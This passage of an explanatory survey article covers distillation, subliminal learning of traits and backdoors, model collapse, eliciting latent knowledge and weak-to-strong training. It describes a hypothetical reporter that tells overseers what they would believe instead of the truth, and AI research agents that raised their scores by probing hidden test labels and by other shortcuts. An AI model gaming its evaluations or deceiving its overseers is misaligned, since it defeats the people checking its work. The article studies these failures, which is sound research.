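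| Temperature | Where the teacher was right | Where the teacher was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2.20 |

As the student's width grew from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the rise in its agreement with the teacher became about 2.4 times as large where the teacher was right and more than five times as large where the teacher was wrong.

In many of the image and sound experiments, the fake teacher produced the most accurate student. With the distorted photos, the fake teacher's best student reached 65.7% accuracy, while the real teacher's best student reached 64.4%. Some of the benefit of distillation therefore comes from softer targets, which discourage overconfidence, rather than from what the teacher has learned.

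Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted an error on purpose. They trained a teacher on a version of the Shakespeare text with every "the" changed to "tha", distilled it into students, and counted how the students completed "th":

| | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control without a teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Student, *α* = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, *α* = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
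| Student, *α* = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The control's 106 completions probably come from words such as "that". The planted error had no visible effect at an *α* of 0.1, but at 0.9 the student copied nearly all of it. This pattern is expected because the teacher's contribution to the gradient is proportional to *α*.

### Students more biased than their teachers

A student can also have a bias that its teacher has mostly overcome. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studies networks that rely on shortcuts. In a dataset called Waterbirds, water birds mostly appear against water, so a network can do well by looking at the background but then fail on a duck in a forest. The researchers trained teachers on two image datasets and two text datasets, using ordinary training and eight methods that discourage shortcuts, and distilled them into students. They measured bias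 as the gap between accuracy on ordinary test examples and accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails.

Students generally did worse than their larger teachers on both kinds of example, and the smallest students lost more of their teachers' resistance to shortcuts. Using a larger teacher did not reliably help. In one comparison with ordinary training, it widened the gap for the smallest student from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

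The researchers also compared distilled students with networks of the same size trained without a teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary examples and hardly changed it on difficult ones, where the shortcut fails. The distilled students count as more biased only because the gap between the two accuracies widened.

Students and teachers also gave different answers fairly often, and students were sometimes right where their teachers were wrong. This is compatible with the finding that students copy their teachers' mistakes, because Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much distillation increases agreement, not whether agreement is complete. Their distilled Shakespeare model still disagreed with its teacher on 18% of characters, compared with 25% for the control.

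The extra bias probably comes from gaps in the training data. If nearly every water bird in the training photos is on water, a teacher that uses the bird and a teacher that uses the background give nearly the same labels. A small student can match the bird-based teacher's labels using the background alone, which may be easier to learn. It may then mislabel ducks in forests that the teacher would have labelled correctly. A student can therefore copy the errors in its targets and add others in cases the targets don't cover.

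### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Filtering out a teacher's visible mistakes does not always stop a student from inheriting its traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The new model is more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

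Students can also inherit traits other than preferences for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) passed to students. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a bias towards a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to the student in seven of eight models, although the shift ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

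Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why sharing initial weights should matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small change *δ*. On any input *x*, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about *J*(*x*)*δ*, where the matrix *J*(*x*) describes how the output responds to each weight. If a student starts from the same model and takes one training step to reduce squared error on *x*, its weights change by a positive multiple of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*δ*. The dot product of that step with *δ* is proportional to the squared length of *J*(*x*)*δ*, which is never negative. To this approximation, the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, even if *x* has nothing to do with the trait. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the dot product can have either sign.

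A text filter cannot remove the trait because the signal lies in which numbers the teacher chooses. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, earlier researchers traced this signal to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens (words, numbers or pieces of them). Ignoring these positions during training removes most of the effect. But finding them involves comparing teachers with different traits, which is difficult when nobody knows which trait to look for.

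Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies. This kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5 to 36% in another family, OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect. The signal can evidently lie in how often numbers appear, their order, or both.

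Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. In one model, adding a vector could not produce four of sixteen animal preferences, and none of those four passed to a student.

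### What limits subliminal learning

The student usually has to be closely related to the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many teacher–student pairs and counted how often a student chose the target animal with a higher probability than every control. The last column gives the median gain in probability among those successful runs:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain (points) |
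|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing starting weights is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

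The student's starting weights mattered less when it learned from the teacher's full probabilities. In that experiment, the student wrote ordinary text without animal names, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. The effect appeared about as consistently in pairs of different models as in pairs of identical ones. The teacher still gave animal names slightly raised probabilities, and removing those names from the loss sharply weakened the effect but did not always eliminate it.

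The effect can also depend on the training setup. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and found that the best number of added weights differed between animals. A student fine-tuned with a model's default instructions named wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% rate before training. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo found it under full fine-tuning, so it does not require LoRA.

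Two results extend the effect to other training methods. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through the scores an AI judge gives, but it found no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method for selecting existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers whose ranking fits a hidden trait. Training on these pairs passes the trait even to unrelated students. Using a different base model for the teacher therefore reduces the risk in some settings but does not remove it.

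### Errors over several generations

A student can become the next teacher, as when Whisper large-v2 transcribed most of the training audio for large-v3. In the linear setting, an error that the student can represent then persists, because the first student removes only what it cannot represent and a second student of the same kind can copy the result exactly. The student of thermometer B kept an eighth of the mean squared error caused by the false readings at noon, and later generations would not reduce it further.

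Errors grow if each generation of models adds to them in the same direction. For example, if each model predicts half the value of its labels and its predictions become the next model's labels, predictions fall to half the true value after one generation and an eighth after three. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that repeated distillation with a penalty on complexity at first reduces overfitting but eventually shrinks all predictions to zero.

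Random errors can also build up, because each generation's errors become part of the next generation's targets. The resulting decline, first described by Shumailov and colleagues, is called *model collapse*. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts their simplest case, in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous generation's curve, and the variance shrinks to zero. The average squared distance from the sample mean underestimates the variance, giving (*N* − 1)/*N* of its true value on average, where *N* is the number of samples. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and below 1% after 500.

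Rare cases can disappear much sooner. A case that appears on average once in 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of being missing from any given set of 1,000. If the next model can produce only what was in its training data, later generations can't recover the missing case.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the old data. They analysed a series of linear models, each trained partly or wholly on labels from the previous one, with fresh random noise added. The first model's expected squared error is *c* = *σ*²*d*/(*N* − *d* − 1), where *σ*² is the variance of the noise, *d* the number of input dimensions and *N* the number of examples. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *cn*. If the datasets accumulate, the error is

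*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The newest dataset is only 1/*n* of the total, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*n* as much and adds 1/*n*² as much squared error. Replacing the old data with a larger synthetic dataset each time gives a result in between. The table shows the error as a multiple of *c*:

| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
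|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" reports that small language models trained on children's stories got worse when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but not when synthetic stories were added to them. In a model that generates faces, adding synthetic images to the originals only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so the language experiments measured drift from those models' writing, including any errors in it.

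The upper limit on error with accumulated data also depends on the new errors being random. If each generation instead shifted its labels by the same amount in the same direction, the researchers' formula for the fitted model implies that the shifts would add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. After 100 generations, the total would be about 4.2 times a single shift, compared with 99 times if new data replaced the old in each generation. Accumulating data therefore greatly slows the growth of a repeated systematic error but does not stop it.

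### What fresh real data changes

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they use the term for different things. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that warnings of catastrophe are based on a misreading of the evidence. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, including error that grows without limit, diversity that shrinks to zero and the loss of particular kinds of data. Accumulating data can keep error from growing without limit while particular kinds of data still disappear, as the missing glasses show.

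*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source. Collapse spreads from models that have no stable source of their own.

Adding real data can reduce an error that would otherwise persist. Suppose a share *r* of each generation's labels is new and correct, covers the same kinds of input as the rest, and the student learns the average label. Each generation then keeps 1 − *r* of the inherited error, so if *r* is 10%, about a third is left after ten generations. If the model-generated labels also gain a new shift *β* in each generation, the error settles at *β*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 9*β* when 10% of the labels are real and *β* when half are.

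This simple calculation fits much of the published work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping a high enough proportion of real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites an argument that accumulating old data only delays collapse, so each generation may need new real data. It also cites a result in which collapse persisted even when real data was mixed with synthetic data.

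The real data must also include the inputs on which the teacher is wrong. If none of the new labels cover those inputs, *r* is zero there, and the error persists however much real data developers add elsewhere.

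## What a strong model copies from a weak supervisor

### Telling the truth or predicting the overseer

A student model that knows more than its teacher might work out the right answer and still learn to give the teacher's wrong one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could happen, using the example of an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond.

The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Its developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads those calculations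 and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on answers from people who have seen the video and the actions.

This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms, so it reports the theft. A *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video would answer, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

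In the earlier notation, the direct translator outputs the truth, *f*(*x*), and the human simulator outputs the overseer's average label, *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*). Under squared loss, the simulator fits the labels better by the average of *b*(*x*)² over the training inputs. If the developers use only cases simple enough for people to judge correctly, *b*(*x*) is zero and the two reporters fit equally well. They differ only on inputs that the overseer systematically mislabels, which such a training set does not contain. If some of those inputs slip in, the simulator fits better.

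Better labels can shrink the blind spots. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the result. The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fit these labels worse than the direct translator would. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the operator still thinks like a human. A reporter could simulate an observer who considers everything a human could think of, and it would still be wrong about tampering too complicated for any human to follow.

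*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of proposed solutions, considers training that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A human simulator could still earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations that fit the video.

These arguments are about what training could produce. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so we can't infer from their work how often real models become human simulators.

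### Weak-to-strong training

To measure how much a strong model copies its supervisor's mistakes, researchers need a supervisor that makes mistakes and a separate set of correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor, which provided both.

In *weak-to-strong training*, researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and use it to label new examples. They then fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune a copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

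PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it is as good as it would have been with correct labels. In one of the experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photos for two newer networks. The table gives their accuracy:

| Student network | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
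| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

ViT-B/8 gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its PGR is 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. It was the more accurate student but had the lower PGR, because its possible gain was larger.

PGR does not measure copying directly, because a student that copies all of its teacher's mistakes gets the same score, 0, as one that corrects some of them and makes equally many new ones.

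### Results with models from the GPT-4 family

The main experiments used pretrained language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language datasets with two possible answers per question, on chess puzzles, and on *reward modelling*, predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to overseeing an AI system.

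| Task | PGR with ordinary training | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

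Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. In chess, however, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without puzzle training. PGR does not show this because it compares the student with its teacher, not with the model before puzzle training.

Burns and colleagues also used the chess puzzles as a rough test of training only on cases that people can judge with confidence. They trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The models did about as well as they had without training, or slightly worse. They had learned little from the easy puzzles that helped with the hard ones. They had no errors to inherit, because the chess labels contained no mistakes. Preliminary results on the language datasets were better.

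When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse, well before the end of the first *epoch*, or pass through the training data. The student was learning to predict the teacher rather than memorising individual labels, since it had not yet seen any example twice. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out examples gained only about 5 points.

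EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, offers an explanation. Pretraining biases the student toward the true answer, but the labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's rules of thumb. Suppose, for example, that describing how the teacher answers takes 1,000 bits more than describing the truth, and that 10% of the labels are wrong. A description based only on the truth must record the wrong labels as random errors, which takes an average of 0.47 bits per label. After about 2,100 labels, the errors take more than 1,000 bits to record, so describing how the teacher answers becomes the shorter option. Gradient descent does not make this comparison explicitly, but more labels should still push it toward imitating the teacher. If the teacher makes no mistakes on the training examples, there are no errors to record, and extra labels favour neither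 explanation.

### How many mistakes students copy

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer. With ordinary training, their rate of agreement was often much higher than the teacher's accuracy, which means that they shared some mistakes. For instance, if a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 85% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer to at least 15% of the questions.

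Larger students agreed with fewer of the teacher's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Part of this trend may come from larger models being better at the task, because when there are only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. The student might also have made some of the shared mistakes without the teacher.

A student model that copies its teacher's answers may still represent better ones in its activations. On a subset of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. The classifier was 72% accurate on the pretrained model and 78% accurate after that model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations, although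 the classifier had to be trained on correct labels.

### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested directly whether the pattern of a teacher's mistakes matters when its accuracy is fixed. They took a language model's internal representation of science questions and trained linear classifiers on it. The teachers used only some of the representation's features, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly. They trained the student on three kinds of label:

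| Labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The limited teacher's own answers | The student was hardly better than the teacher and copied many of its mistakes |
| Correct answers, flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the teacher's | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| One limited teacher's answers, with random flips added | The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips |

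The last result separates the two kinds of error most clearly, because the student removed the random flips but kept the teacher's systematic mistakes, as the theory of filtering predicts.

They then repeated the comparison by fine-tuning whole language models. For each set of labels, they started from correct labels and flipped enough to match a weak model's accuracy. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a model trained on correct labels was least sure or most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets, although all were equally accurate.

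The course of training also differed by type of label error. With random label flips, students often kept improving throughout. With flips on the longest questions, they learned the errors quickly, because question length is easy to detect. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved at first and learned the errors later.

In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and asked for the student's opinion. The student could then imitate the teacher's labels just by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, which means the students performed barely better than their teachers.

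A question will not usually contain the human overseer's verdict, but future models may still predict that verdict well because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. The students in the main experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may underestimate how much a strong model will copy from people.

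A second concern is that the students may have seen similar questions and answers during pretraining, which would make the right answers unusually easy to draw out. The image experiment avoids this problem because its students had learned from unlabelled pictures. Their PGRs of 0.42 and 0.58 show that a student can also recover knowledge it has learned only indirectly.

### Letting the student disagree

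Burns and colleagues improved their results by mixing the student's own opinion into its training target. Their *confidence loss* uses the target

(1 − *α*) × teacher's label + *α* × student's rounded prediction

For a question with two possible answers, the label is the teacher's probability that one of them is right. The student's prediction is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

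The table shows two examples in which the true value is 1 and *α* is 0.75. For simplicity, it rounds predictions at 0.5.

| | Student right, teacher wrong | Student wrong, teacher right |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's label | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Student's prediction | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Student's rounded prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Combined target | 0.825 | 0.175 |

In both examples, the combined target favours the student's answer over the teacher's. In the first, this reinforces a correct answer that ordinary training would weaken, but in the second it reinforces an error that ordinary training would correct. Once *α* exceeds 0.5, the target always favours the student's answer, however confident the teacher is. For the largest students, *α* passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, a student's answer to a question can change mainly through what it learns from other questions.

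The actual method sets the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch become 1 and half become 0. This stops the student from becoming confident that every answer is the same, but it assumes the developers know how common each answer should be.

With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with the teacher less, mainly because they copied fewer of its mistakes. In a few settings, they matched the correct answers more often than the labels they had been trained on. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also hardly helped when the question included the teacher's label, where average PGR was 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although some individual tasks improved more.

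The method works when the student is usually right where it disagrees with its teacher. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on image-and-text models that train themselves, uses a measure that helps explain the risk: the share of labels that are wrong where the model is wrong, minus the share that are wrong where the model is right. If a teacher makes random mistakes on 30% of all questions, the measure is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and the mistakes tend to average out. If the labels are the model's own predictions, they are wrong exactly when the model is, so the measure is 1 and training reinforces the model's mistakes. The confidence loss mixes the student's own predictions into the target, but it can still help because a strong student's predictions contain fewer mistakes than the teacher's labels.

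But the same loss can reinforce a student's wrong idea of the task. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that are more salient to the model than truthfulness and that people cannot detect. A student trained to favor its own predictions could settle on one of those features. Burns and colleagues found that the loss sometimes made students worse on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

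EleutherAI's experiments support the basic effect more strongly than they support the confidence loss. Its researchers trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model about a sixteenth of its size. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also found that the loss helped little with models of roughly these sizes, so the two results are compatible.

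EleutherAI also tried training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, but this did not consistently help. Dropping the labels that conflicted most with the student's internal representation generally made results worse.

Newer methods use other ways to avoid copying the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, based on the teacher's internal activations, and trains the student only on the labels predicted to be correct. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two weak models, one better at the task, and applies the difference between them to the strong model. In principle, the subtraction removes mistakes that both weak models make but leaves those that only the better one makes.

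### Methods found by AI researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much higher PGR from methods developed by nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Reward modelling had been the hardest task for Burns and colleagues, so this is a large improvement, though the agents used much smaller models and different data.

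*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The best relies heavily on the student's existing knowledge. It searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, using the fact that a consistent judge should reverse its verdict when the two replies swap places. This search does not determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that matches the teacher's labels more often. It then gives more weight to training examples where this internal signal matches the teacher's label, and adjusts the student to make its answers more confident and consistent.

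The teacher's mistakes have little influence on a method like this, because the teacher mostly indicates which task the student should do. But a student can be consistent and still be wrong, as when it always prefers the longer reply and so reverses its verdict whenever the replies swap places.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines its label with the student's opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is

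(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.31. The method then trains the student on these revised probabilities and repeats the calculation with the student's new predictions. Because the method has no correct labels, it has to infer the teacher's reliability partly from the student's predictions. When both models make the same error, it can therefore treat the wrong label as reliable.

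A third method reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the labels that best fit the student's representation. It favours labels that the student can predict and that match the labels of similar examples. This removes isolated mistakes, but it could keep a mistake that affects a whole group of similar inputs.

### Transfer, cheating and the need for correct labels

To test whether the methods work elsewhere, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and coding tasks, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much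 weaker for code.

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the method improved accuracy at predicting preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. They suspect they did not draw out the large model's opinions well enough, since they tried only a simple choice between A and B. The trial does not show whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would work on a large model.

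The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some discovered correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. It chose the chat task for the main search because that task was harder to cheat on.

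A subtler problem is that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some repeatedly kept whichever random variation scored best. Suppose the gap between teacher and ceiling is 15 points and the test has 2,000 questions. Chance alone would then typically shift a PGR by about 0.06, and the best of 100 equally good methods could appear up to about 0.16 better than it is. This selection might explain the last part of the rise to 0.97, but not most of the improvement over 0.23. The 0.94 on mathematics is also evidence against this explanation.

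The students never trained on the correct labels, but the agents' search depended on them. The scoring server needed those labels to compute each PGR, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next. A developer whose model is more capable than its overseers could not compute such scores for the questions that matter most. Anthropic hopes that methods found on tasks with known answers will also work on tasks without them, but the mixed results on coding and Claude Sonnet 4 show that developers cannot assume this. EleutherAI, whose results varied widely between datasets, concludes that developers need a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision to check whether a student has learned the right thing.

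Later work by the same group used agents on problems that are easier to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The paper used public benchmarks to judge whether each method worked, and it distinguishes this from tasks where flawed human judgment could miss an error.

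## When the overseer and the student make the same mistakes

An overseer can catch only the mistakes it does not make itself. Suppose an AI overseer and a student each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 900 right, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 810 | 90 |
| Overseer wrong | 90 | 10 |

The overseer catches 90 of the student's 100 mistakes and approves the other 10. If the models shared no mistakes, the bottom right cell would be 0 and the overseer would catch all 100. If they shared every mistake, that cell would be 100 and the overseer would catch none. Both models are 90% accurate in all three cases, so you can't judge from accuracy alone how useful one is for checking the other.

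Shared mistakes also raise the student's score, because an overseer with no answer key marks an answer as correct when it would have given the same one. If both models are right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, the student scores 80% when they share no mistakes, 82% when their mistakes are unrelated and 100% when they share all of them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap with a statistic called CAPA:

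similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example it is 0.82, so the similarity is 0 if the models' mistakes are unrelated, 1 if they share all their mistakes and −0.11 if they share none. When a question has several wrong options, two models agree on a mistake only if they choose the same one. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

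### Similar judges and similar students

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the judged models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%.

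This need not involve favouritism, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer it would also have given. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key. Scoring against this key overrated models that were less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models.

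Similarity also matters in weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss to train 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of their fine-tuned teachers. Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers before training (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the models. With those differences held fixed, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation. The researchers also caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

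Dissimilar teachers may help because they contain information that their students lack. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teacher got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. The students trained by weak teachers answered 42% of these correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the teacher, although some of the correct answers could be due to chance variation between training runs.

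### When the teacher and student see different data

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, show that a student may gain nothing if its data contain a different mix of cases from its teacher's. In the Waterbirds photographs, for example, water birds with a forest background are a minority group. Let *a* be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, *u* its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student, and *t* its share of the test data. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of labels and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. Its gain over the teacher is then proportional to

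*k* + *S* × [(*t* − *a*)² − (*u* − *a*)²]

Here *k* is a positive number that depends on the teacher, and *S* measures how different the two groups look to the teacher. If *u* equals *a*, the student always gains. If *a* is 40%, *u* is 10% and *t* is 50%, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the gain disappears once *S* exceeds 12.5*k*, however many labels the student receives.

Balancing only the student's data can therefore backfire. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the teacher's data and 50% of the test. The bracket is 0.16 if the minority also makes up 10% of the student's data, but 0 if it makes up half. An intuitive explanation is that the teacher is least reliable on cases it rarely saw, and balancing gives it more of them to label. In experiments on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, gains generally shrank as the minority's shares of the teacher's and student's data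 moved apart. The researchers trained only the last layer of each network, so the results may differ when the whole network is trained.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training. After the student has learned from the teacher's labels, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the teacher's labels for those. The new loss is

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

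where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −log *p*, this multiplies each label's pull on the student by *p*^*q*. If *q* is 0.5, a label that the student considers 81% likely keeps nine tenths of its pull, while one that it considers 1% likely keeps only a tenth. The student can thus largely ignore labels that it confidently rejects.

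Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the datasets. It does not require anyone to identify the minority examples. When a teacher with unbalanced data labelled balanced data for the student, choosing confident examples helped most, adding 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the new loss. The selection tended to discard minority examples, which made the student's data more like the teacher's. But it would not remove a mistake that both models make confidently.

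### Confident mistakes where the teacher is unsure

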